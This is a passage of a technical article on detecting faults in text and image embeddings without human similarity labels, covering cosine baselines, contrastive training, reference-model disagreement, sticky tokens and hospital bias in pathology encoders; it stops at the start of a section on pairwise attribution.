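# Finding faults in learned embeddings without similarity labels

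## What an embedding is and how its similarities can be wrong

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to an input such as a sentence, a photograph or a medical scan. Developers train the model to give similar inputs nearby vectors, and other software treats closeness as a measure of similarity. For example, a search engine returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, and a deduplication filter merges two texts whose vectors are nearly identical. One model can handle several kinds of input. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a model with 744 million parameters that places text, images, video and audio in a common space.

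An embedding can place two items close together for the wrong reason. Two photographs may be close because both contain the same logo, and two sentences because they share most of their words. Human similarity ratings would expose some of these faults, but many collections have none. Finding the faults without ratings requires looking inside the model and using whatever else is known about the data.

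### From input to vector

The network that computes an embedding is called an encoder. It consists of layers, which are functions applied in sequence, each to the output of the one before. In a text encoder, the first layer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and the later layers adjust each token's vector based on the others. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, write this as a composition, $F = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, often with a last step that reduces the token vectors to a single vector of fixed size, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last token's vector. Many image encoders work similarly, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

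The activations between the input and the final embedding are intermediate representations, and a user can average those to make an embedding instead. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, treat every layer of a language model as a candidate embedding. A sentence therefore has as many possible embeddings as the model has layers, and its similarity to other sentences can differ between them.

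Two formulas do most of the comparing. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ with $d$ numbers each, the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

$$u \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i v_i$$

Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \|u\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i^2}$$

The vectors $u = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,3)$ have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling $v$ doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from −1 to 1. Some encoders scale every embedding to length one, which makes the dot product and the cosine equal. Either can serve as the similarity score, but the score doesn't show which words or pixels produced it, since a single coordinate of an embedding rarely stands for anything a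 person could name.

### How contrastive training places inputs

Most current embedding models owe their geometry to contrastive training. Developers first collect pairs that ought to lie close together, such as a picture and its caption or two phrasings of one question. They then adjust the encoder until each item lies nearer to its partner than to the other items in the same batch. Google's team trained the model in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) this way on a large scale. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss, which *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives as

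$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(q_i, k_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(q_i, k_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $q_i$ is an item's embedding, $k_i^{+}$ is its partner's, and the $k_j$ are the embeddings of the partner and the $N-1$ other candidates. The fraction is the partner's share of the sum over all $N$ candidates, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Training therefore pulls partners' embeddings together and pushes the other embeddings in the batch away.

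The temperature $\tau$ controls how large a gap the encoder needs between the cosines of matching and non-matching pairs. At $\tau = 0.07$, a matching pair at cosine 0.9 outweighs a non-matching pair at 0.5 by $e^{0.4/0.07}$, about 300 to one. At $\tau = 0.01$, a gap of only 0.06 gives a ratio of about 400 to one, so the encoder can reach a low loss even when all its cosines lie in a narrow range.

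The loss doesn't depend on why two items were paired, so any feature that singles out an item's partner will lower the loss, including one the developers never thought of. Their choice of pairs also determines what "similar" means for the finished model. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that a model trained on paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct long answer, because the two are worded so differently.

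### False matches, false separations and right matches for the wrong reason

A false match is a pair of inputs that the model places close together even though they differ in a way that matters for the application. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a guard in an AI agent system that compared rewritten instructions with their originals and was meant to raise an alarm when their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The guard raised no alarm for any of the 56 meaning-breaking edits in the audit. In one of them, an instruction that began "Withhold the study drug" was rewritten to begin "Administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.9608.

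Shared wording, a surface feature, explains much of this. Adding or changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly every word. In Frias's test pairs, a reversal and its original shared about 72% of all the words that appeared in either, compared with about 6% for a faithful full rewrite and its original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points to the same problem with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which also receive a high cosine similarity.

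At least some encoders register the change in meaning in a reversal, but in ordinary pairs the difference in wording outweighs it. Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original's words. In the two best of nine encoder configurations, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79 to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those percentages are rough because each group had only ten pairs.

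The opposite fault is a false separation, in which inputs that are alike in what matters end up far apart. In pathology, for example, the same piece of tissue can look different when recorded by different scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested seven pathology encoders on a public collection of tissue images from 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given an image of one spot, the encoder had to pick out another scanner's image of the same spot from 256 candidates. Before any repair, the encoders ranked the right image first in 75 to 98% of cases, or 56 to 83% when the stain changed instead of the scanner. Guessing would succeed once in 256 tries, so the encoders do capture information about the tissue. But for some of them, changing the scanner puts a different piece of tissue closer than the right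 one about a quarter of the time. The stain figures somewhat overstate the fault, because different stains require neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

A single test can catch both faults. Rizwan and colleagues tested encoders on sentence triplets such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", its paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a distractor that replaces "inside" with "outside". An encoder passes only if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two recent encoders trained for similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor was about a different person or place, but did much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the motorcycle example.

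The hardest fault to notice is when a model correctly places two similar inputs close together, but does so because of an irrelevant feature they share. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP correctly gave two photographs of garbage trucks similar embeddings, but tracing the similarity back to the pixels showed that it relied on a textual logo in the lower left corner of both pictures. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. In a similar result with chest X-rays, the similarity relied on writing on the scans.

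CLIP's reliance on text in images is understandable given its contrastive training, since legible text in a picture is a good clue to its caption. But when the researchers inserted the logo into every image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5% on eight kinds of truck. Comparing similarity scores with human ratings would not have revealed this problem, because a person would also have rated the two garbage trucks as similar.

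### Why a cosine has no absolute meaning

Whether a cosine of 0.7 is high depends on the encoder. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated inputs would typically have cosines within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of 0, where $d is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is 0.04. Real encoders often give unrelated inputs much higher cosines. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine of random pairs for nineteen encoders. It was 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.308 for BGE-large, 0.696 for E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2, a language model that was not trained for this kind of comparison.

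A little geometry shows how unrelated sentences can score so high. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a vector $c$ that all inputs share and a part of its own, $a$ for one input and $b$ for another. Let $a$ and $b$ have equal length and stand at right angles to each other and to $c$, so that the inputs have nothing individual in common. Then

$$\cos(c+a,\; c+b) = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|a\|^2}$$

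If the shared part makes up 70% of each embedding's squared length, any two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.70, which is roughly the cosine between unrelated inputs in E5-large.

A fixed cutoff therefore means very different things in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged a human rating of 0.763 in one encoder and 0.189 in another. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or more. A raw cosine cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet and 84.5% with gte-base.

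An encoder with a high baseline can still order pairs well, because the average cosine of random pairs only sets where the scale starts. The encoder e5-base gave 82.6% of Tacheny's test pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, yet of the six encoders tested, it ordered the pairs most like people did. GPT-2 is a worse case because its ordering is damaged too. Parupudi found 41% of its variance in a single coordinate, which dominates the others.

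The practical remedy is to compare each score with the model's scores for a large random sample of pairs from the collection. A cosine of 0.75 would be unusually high in all-MiniLM-L6 but barely above average in E5-large. The result also depends on the comparison group. The 0.9608 for the study drug would be extreme among random sentences, but it was ordinary among the edited instructions in Frias's audit, where faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. This comparison can show that a pair is unusually close for the model, but not that the closeness is correct.

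### Similarity labels and what can stand in for them

A similarity label is a human judgement of how similar two inputs are, used as ground truth. Benchmarks provide these labels for everyday sentences. The STS Benchmark contains sentence pairs that people scored from 0 to 5, with 5,749 pairs for training and 1,379 for testing. SICK-R has nearly 10,000 pairs scored from 1 to 5 for relatedness. The scores in STR-2022 are derived from annotators' repeated choices of the most and least related of four pairs.

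Such labels can be used to convert a model's cosines into human ratings. Tacheny fitted an increasing curve for each encoder on the STS training pairs, after which a score of 0.8 meant about the same for all six. On SICK-R and STR-2022, the same curves predicted ratings that were too low. Tacheny considers it most plausible that the annotators had different instructions, although the sentences also differed. In either case, labels made for one purpose may not suit another.

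Similarity labels often don't exist outside everyday language. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), who worked on historical astronomical tables, explain in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* that a labeller would have to study many pairs closely and give each an exact number. A thousand scans make 499,500 pairs, which would take an expert over 8,000 hours at one minute each. Labelling only a sample would take less time, but the expert would still have to decide whether two dense pages of figures are 0.6 or 0.7 alike.

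Having no similarity labels is a different situation from having no information. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, had no ratings of pairs, but they did know the cancer type and the hospital behind each of 2,000 tissue images. For every image they took the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space and computed

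$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

with both counts summed over all images. Only one of ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest images behind the error came from the patient's own hospital in more than 95% of cases, where chance would give 20%. Those are false matches, and two columns of ordinary record-keeping were enough to find them.

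| What may remain | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels, such as a diagnosis | Close pairs from different classes | How similar two members of one class are, and why they match |
| Records of origin, such as hospital or scanner | Whether neighbours share a source more often than a subject | Influences that nobody recorded |
| A second model | Pairs on which the two models disagree | Which model is wrong, and any fault they share |
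| Pairs built to differ in a known way | How strongly one chosen change moves the embedding | Changes nobody thought to build |
| A person's inspection of a few pairs | Whether a match rests on something relevant | How common the fault is |

Using a second model takes few resources, and the two models disagree often enough to be useful. Tacheny compared which of two sentence pairs different encoders rated as more similar. Any two encoders disagreed in 8 to 15% of cases, depending on the encoders.

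Constructed pairs need more care, because building them can introduce a new confound. Frias compared reversals close in wording with paraphrases distant in wording, as people naturally write them. For 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, the reversal outscored the paraphrase in every comparison. With the overlap in wording balanced, the same encoders ranged from slightly worse than chance to fairly good.

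## Finding suspicious pairs without similarity labels

A collection of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is far too many to read when the collection is large. For instance, 616,767 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, make about 190 billion pairs. Sorting the pairs by similarity score mostly brings up near-duplicates, and most of those belong together. Finding wrong pairs therefore requires a separate sign that a high-scoring pair is wrong. That sign can come from a second model, an edit that should have little effect, or a record of where each item came from.

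### Disagreement with a reference model

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) looked for faults in CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators of the time used to turn a prompt into a vector. If two prompts mean different things but have nearly the same embedding, a generator will probably draw the same picture for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. Their program, MultiMon, searches for it in three stages. Because it compares embeddings, it doesn't need to generate any pictures.

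The first stage scores every pair of sentences in a collection with both CLIP and a reference model, the text-only encoder DistilRoBERTa. MultiMon discards pairs with a DistilRoBERTa similarity above 0.7, since those sentences may mean the same thing. It keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, about as many as would fit in the prompt for the next stage. The search found far more erroneous agreements than that, with 2,131,440 from MS-COCO (about one pair in 90,000) and 33,922 from SNLI, a collection of sentences written for research on logical inference.

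In the second stage, a language model receives the 150 pairs and must list types of failure that are general but specific enough for someone to produce more examples. GPT-4 listed 14 across the two collections, including negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", spatial relations, numbers, and confusion about who does what to whom. Claude v1.3 listed 11 and GPT-3.5 listed 8. Differences in time turned up only in MS-COCO, and differences in number only in SNLI.

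The third stage tests these descriptions. For each description, GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs, such as "A girl pushing a boy" and "A boy pushing a girl". Tong and colleagues then counted how many pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. They chose this threshold by having people compare generated pictures with their prompts. The share of pairs with a wrong picture rose with CLIP similarity and jumped to about 65% at 0.88.

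The test confirmed only some of GPT-4's descriptions. The share of new pairs that passed the threshold was 100% for negation, 98.7% for quantifiers and 91.5% for swapped roles, but 35.3% for differences in attributes such as colour and 1.2% for homonyms (words with several meanings). A language model's summary of suspicious pairs therefore remains a hypothesis about the encoder until it is tested on new pairs.

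GPT-4 might also have been repeating weaknesses described in its training data. To check, Tong and colleagues repeated the request without the scraped pairs. GPT-4 then named only 2 of the 14 failures, homonyms and "subtle differences". On average, 29.3% of the new pairs it wrote for those two passed the threshold. So most of the useful descriptions depended on the scraped pairs.

Finally, Tong and colleagues tested whether the faults affected generated pictures. They took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that differed only in starting with random MS-COCO pairs. They ran each pair through one of four image generators and labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, against 20.5% of the baseline's. The generators date from 2023, so these rates don't describe current ones, but the gap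 is good evidence that the search found more than ordinary difficult prompts. About 9% of MultiMon's prompts were false alarms, meaning the annotators thought both prompts in the pair described the same picture.

The cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.88 suit only these two encoders, since the same cosine indicates different degrees of similarity in different models. It is safer to set both cutoffs by rank, for example by taking pairs whose cosine is both in the top 0.1% for the model being examined and in the bottom half for the reference model.

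### Image pairs on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagree

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to images. Its reference model was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions and tends to preserve more visual detail than CLIP. The researchers searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

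They then compared the pictures by eye and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the differences were real and easy to see. GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint, colour, and whether a particular feature is present.

The inspection was necessary because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right. CLIP placed the left-facing and right-facing dogs close together, which works for someone searching for photographs of dogs but is a false match for a system that has to describe which way an animal is moving.

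CLIP-blind pairs have since become a standard test. In one version, with 15 pairs for each pattern, a model has to match two pictures to two captions, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original CLIP scored 19.3%, and the best of ten CLIP-style encoders scored 39.3%. *un²CLIP* (2025) used the test to evaluate a repaired CLIP, and *VisualScratchpad* (2026) used the pictures to inspect a model's internal features. Comparisons with the original CLIP need some care because the pairs were selected for confusing that model, which gives almost any other encoder an advantage.

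*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to resemble DINOv2, the model that had helped select the pairs. This was a further advantage, but accuracy rose by only 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points in three versions of CLIP.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributed the failures to CLIP's image encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, objected that the encoder's output still contains much of the seemingly missing information. They tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. On the caption-matching test, LLaVA-1.5 got 49.6% of pairs right, compared with 20.7% for CLIP.

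The two systems differ mainly in what they take from the encoder. CLIP compares a single vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the single vector, its accuracy on a set of left-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. They also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an embedding model, which matched 95.1% of these pairs when the input included the question and none when it did not. A CLIP-blind pair is therefore evidence of a fault in the final embedding, but not evidence that the encoder failed to encode the difference. This distinction is important for deciding where to look for the cause, though it makes no practical difference to a search engine that stores only final embeddings.

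Pairs can also be an inefficient way to describe a fault that affects hundreds of items. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, compare two models on whole groups. Let $K_1$ be the table of similarities between all $n$ items under the first model, and $K_2$ the same table under the second. Their method, SPEC, takes the difference

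$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\,(K_1 - K_2)$$

and computes its eigenvectors, which here are lists of weights, one per item. An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue puts most of its weight on items that the first model groups together and the second doesn't. Large negative eigenvalues indicate the reverse, so one calculation can examine both models.

For example, suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures. The first model gives a similarity of 1 to every pair within a group of 100 and 0 to all other pairs, while the second model gives 0 to every pair. The largest eigenvalue is then 99/10,000, or about 0.01, which is nearly the group's share of the collection. Its eigenvector has equal weights on the 100 pictures in the group and zero elsewhere.

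SPEC is therefore good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. A single false match in a million items would have almost no effect on the leading eigenvectors. The method also needs an adjustment when the typical cosine between unrelated items differs between the two models. If it is 0.7 in one and 0 in the other, the largest group SPEC finds will be the entire collection.

Jalali and colleagues prove that a much smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full $n \times n$ table, which makes the calculation practical. With cosine similarity, the smaller matrix has as many rows as the two embedding dimensions added together, so two 768-dimensional encoders need 1,536 rows however many pictures there are. The total computation grows in proportion to $n$, rather than to $n^3$ as it would for the full table.

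### When both models share a blind spot

A reference model can only help find false matches that it doesn't make itself. If both models place "Withhold the study drug" next to "Administer the study drug", the pair never reaches the list of suspicious pairs. This is a serious limitation for text, because sharing many words raises two sentences' similarity score in many encoders.

MultiMon's filter probably removes many genuine false matches along with the duplicates. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings have a DistilRoBERTa similarity above their 0.7 cutoff. When annotators judged MultiMon's GPT-4-written pairs, most pairs described different pictures at every level of DistilRoBERTa similarity, including the highest.

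Different encoders can also share faults. Tong and colleagues gave 27 prompts that had caused trouble with CLIP to two image generators with other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses T5, failed on 70.8% of them and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%. They suggest that the data used to train these encoders may have common gaps. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the prompts came from the figures of an earlier version of their paper and were presumably striking examples. An image generator can also draw the wrong picture from a good embedding.

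The usual approach is to choose a reference model that was trained differently, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* did with DINOv2. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so training a model to match images with captions does little to make it encode that detail. Training on images alone avoids that particular problem. Blind spots do differ between encoders. When Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on T5 instead of CLIP, two of the eight failures they found were specific to T5, which confused "he" with "they" and sunrise with midnight.

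MultiMon's third stage also gives some protection against faults that DistilRoBERTa shares, because the new pairs don't have to pass its filter. If DistilRoBERTa separates even a few pairs of sentences that differ by a negation, GPT-4 can recognise the pattern and write many more, including ones that DistilRoBERTa would have missed. But a fault that DistilRoBERTa shares in every case will never appear among the examples given to GPT-4.

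Another option is to replace the reference model with people. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) selected image pairs with a CLIP cosine between 0.96 and 0.99 and had people pick out those that looked clearly different. The upper limit excluded nearly identical pictures. This takes less work than creating similarity labels, because a person only has to notice a difference, not score it. However, someone still has to look at every candidate pair, and the method only covers the narrow range of scores that the researchers chose.

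None of these remedies helps when CLIP correctly matches two images for the wrong reason, as with the two garbage trucks, because a good reference model would also match them. Finding the logo's influence requires changing the input.

### Inserting something that should not matter

Adding a meaningless word to a sentence should hardly change its similarity to other sentences. A large change is suspicious, even if nobody has rated the original sentences. In 2024, users of the data science site Kaggle reported such a case in Sentence-T5, a widely used family of text encoders. Adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times to an English sentence made it more similar to an unrelated one.

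Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, investigated with sentences from Wikipedia. Adding "and" repeatedly to one sentence of a pair had little effect on the similarity. Adding "lucrarea" moved the similarity towards about 0.8, whether it had started lower or higher. They call such a token sticky. Formally, let $I(s_2,t,n)$ be the sentence $s_2$ after someone has inserted $n$ copies of the token $t$ at the beginning, at the end or in random positions. Then $t$ is sticky if

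$$\left|\,\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,\, I(s_2,t,n)) - u\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ and all three ways of inserting it. Here $u$ is the average cosine between the tokens in the model's vocabulary, each embedded as if it were a sentence, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance set separately for each model. The value of $u$ varies widely, from 0.19 in all-mpnet-base-v2 to 0.88 in sup-simcse-roberta-base.

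Chen and colleagues conjecture that sticky tokens are possible because the embeddings of most encoders occupy a narrow cone. The shared vector $c$ from the previous section gives some intuition for this. If the inserted copies of a token outweigh the rest of the sentence, the sentence's embedding ends up close to that of the token alone. The resulting embedding contains $c$ but little that is specific to the sentence, so its cosine with the embedding of any other sentence will be near the model's baseline.

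Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so their program, the Sticky Token Detector, narrows the search first. It keeps only sentence pairs with a similarity below $u$, where the pull is easiest to detect. It also removes tokens that can't be decoded into text, or that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) would never produce. For each remaining token, it inserts eight copies into one sentence of five sampled pairs and computes a sticky score for each way of inserting them:

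$$SS(t) = \frac{M^{+} + \alpha F^{+}}{M^{-} + \beta F^{-} + \mathrm{Sim}(s_1,t) + \gamma}$$

$M^{+}$ is the sum of all increases in similarity and $M^{-}$ is the sum of all decreases, while $F^{+}$ and $F^{-}$ are the shares of pairs whose similarity rose and fell. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much these shares count, and $\gamma$ prevents division by zero. The term $\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,t)$ lowers the score of a token that is related to the other sentence, because adding "dog" to a sentence should make it more similar to one about dogs.

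Suppose that a token changes the similarities of five pairs by +0.30, +0.25, +0.20, +0.10 and −0.05. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 0.1 for illustration, and a similarity of 0.1 between token and sentence, the score is 0.93/0.17, or about 5.5. If the changes of 0.20 and 0.10 had been decreases, the score would be 0.59/0.51, or about 1.2. The score is therefore higher for tokens that consistently raise similarity than for tokens that raise it in some pairs and lower it in others.

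The program adds up each token's scores over the sampled pairs and the three ways of inserting it, then shortlists the top 2% of tokens. It checks each shortlisted token against the definition of a sticky token, using all the sentence pairs it kept. Of the 30,522 tokens in all-MiniLM-L6's vocabulary, 23,699 passed the first filter, 474 made the shortlist and 21 were confirmed as sticky.

Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens across 40 model checkpoints. The count ranged from 2 in SFR-Embedding-2_R to 103 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with no consistent relation to model size or vocabulary size. About 7% of the 868 were special tokens, such as the marker for the end of a text, and about 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet. Others were ordinary words, such as "carpet" and "human" in e5-base.

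Chen and colleagues tested whether sticky tokens do harm by inserting them into the texts of standard benchmarks and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen normal tokens. Two of the benchmarks, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (health questions), test retrieval.

| Encoder | Benchmark | Unchanged text | Normal token added | Sticky token added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | SciFact | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
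| sentence-t5-base | NFCorpus | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| instructor-base | SciFact | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| instructor-base | NFCorpus | 30.76 | 29.77 | 23.11 |
| e5-base | SciFact | 71.88 | 71.36 | 70.95 |
| e5-base | NFCorpus | 37.09 | 37.15 | 37.01 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | SciFact | 73.91 | 74.51 | 72.63 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | NFCorpus | 37.61 | 37.70 | 37.79 |

The losses are severe for sentence-t5-base, which lost more than half its score on NFCorpus, but tiny for e5-base. Both models have 21 confirmed sticky tokens, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to the damage. In clustering, a normal token sometimes did more damage than a sticky one. On a set of biology preprints, instructor-base fell from 26.40 to 18.05 with a normal token and only to 26.05 with a sticky one. Anyone who finds a sticky token should therefore measure its effect on their own task before spending effort on it.

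Chen and colleagues took most of their sentences from the STS benchmarks and SICK-R, which come with human similarity ratings, but neither the sticky score nor the definition uses those ratings. They chose these collections because the sentences were already paired. Sentences from a company's own documents would also work if they are varied enough.

The detector needs access to the model's vocabulary, which providers of closed models often don't publish. It can also miss a token that mainly pushes similar sentences apart, because it discards the pairs that would show this. It finds tokens that could cause trouble but doesn't measure how often they occur in real text.

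The broader limitation of insertion tests is that someone has to decide what to insert. A program can try every entry in a vocabulary, but there is no complete list of logos, watermarks, page borders or turns of phrase. The researchers who inserted a logo into pictures of trucks knew which logo to use because they had already traced CLIP's similarity back to it.

### Neighbours that share a source

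Records of where images came from can reveal an unwanted influence on an embedding before anyone knows what it looks like. If images from one hospital tend to be each other's nearest neighbours, something about the hospital affects the embedding, even if people can't see it. Research on this is most developed in pathology because large collections of tissue images usually record each slide's source.

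*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of difference between hospitals. Some of the resulting differences are visible. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows tissue of the same type from two Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon collection, and the images from Utrecht are more purple than those from Nijmegen.

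The simplest test is to train a classifier to predict the hospital from the embedding. De Jong and colleagues found that a linear classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the hospital in 99.3% of cases and the cancer type in 83.0%. A later, larger study tested 20 models on PathoROB, a benchmark of around 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that announced the results in June 2026, classifiers could recover the hospital from every model's embeddings, with accuracies of 88 to 98%.

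These accuracies show that the embeddings contain information about the hospital, but not that this information determines which images are close together. A classifier can use a few directions in the embedding that have little effect on the cosine. In BIFOLD's plots of the Camelyon images, Phikon-v2's embeddings split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital. A search for similar cases would therefore be much more likely to match images by hospital with Phikon-v2, even though both models contain information about the hospital.

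Studies of neighbours and clusters address this more directly. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) introduced a measure based on the silhouette, a standard statistic that compares an item's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Here the groups are hospitals, so a high value means each hospital's images form a tight cluster of their own. The measure needs no diagnoses. Images from the same hospital clustered strongly in the embeddings of one model, PLIP, and were more spread out in those of another, KEEP.

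*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied the silhouette measure and the neighbour ratio to whole slides, averaging the embeddings of each slide's patches. The two measures agreed well. Models whose embeddings clustered less by hospital also had a higher ratio of neighbours from the same biological class to neighbours from the same hospital. Models trained on images and text did better than those trained on images alone, and BIFOLD reports the same tendency. Training with text does not guarantee a good result, however, since PLIP was also trained on images and text.

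| Study | What the researchers embedded | Record of origin | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Jong and colleagues | Image patches | Hospital or other tissue source | Cancer type |
| PathoROB, as described by BIFOLD | Image patches | Medical centre | 28 biological classes, such as tumour or normal |
| *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* | Skin cancer images | Medical centre | None for the silhouette measure |
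| *Do Center Biases Propagate?* | Whole slides | Medical centre | None for the silhouette measure, biological class for the ratio |

None of these records is a similarity label, but class labels help to interpret the results. A specialist centre may receive more advanced cancers than a general hospital, and its images would then cluster together for medical reasons. The silhouette measure on its own can't distinguish this from the influence of a stain. PathoROB's developers reduced the problem by selecting balanced sets of images. In one part of the benchmark, they compared two cancer types from the same two hospitals at a time, across 94 such combinations.

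Balance also affects how to read the neighbour ratio. If a collection has two diagnoses and five hospitals, all equally common and evenly mixed, then even in an embedding that contained no information, half of an image's neighbours would share its diagnosis and a fifth would share its hospital, for a ratio of 2.5. A value above 1 is therefore meaningful only when there are about as many classes as hospitals, as in de Jong and colleagues' collection, which had five of each. Other users should compare their ratio with the ratio after shuffling the embeddings. They should also leave out neighbours from the same slide as the image, because these share both its diagnosis and its hospital and push the ratio towards 1.

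Grouping by hospital is most harmful when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* varied the strength of this relationship in the training data, from none to very strong, and measured how accurately classifiers built on the embeddings identified the diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the relationship grew stronger, across models and datasets. BIFOLD describes an extreme case in which a model labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

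To find particular pairs behind these statistics, one can list each image's close neighbours that come from the same hospital but have a different diagnosis, which De Jong and colleagues call same-centre confounders. Comparing the image and its confounder with a third image, which has the same diagnosis as the first but comes from another hospital and is placed further away, shows what the model got wrong. One can then use an attribution method to look for the feature that brought the wrong pair together. The same procedure would work for product photographs from different sellers, or for documents that different offices wrote on their own templates.

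This approach can't find influences that nobody recorded, such as a change of staining fluid. It also can't easily detect correct matches made for the wrong reason. When two neighbouring images share both a diagnosis and a hospital, the records don't show whether the diagnosis or the hospital brought them together.

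## Splitting a similarity score into contributions from feature pairs

The searches described so far find pairs of inputs that the model may have placed close together for a bad reason. Attribution can help find that reason by dividing a model's output into contributions from parts of its input. Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which take one input at a time. These methods produce a heatmap with one number for each pixel or word. A similarity score depends on two inputs, so explaining it requires a number for each feature pair, which consists of one feature from each input.

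### Why a heatmap over one input is not enough

Suppose two photographs each show a cat and a dog, and a model gives them a similarity score of 2. The model might match cat with cat and dog with dog, with each match contributing 1. A worse model might match each cat with the dog in the other photograph, again with each match contributing 1. The heatmaps would be identical, since every animal contributes 1 in both cases. Only a table with a row for each feature of the first photograph and a column for each feature of the second would show the difference.

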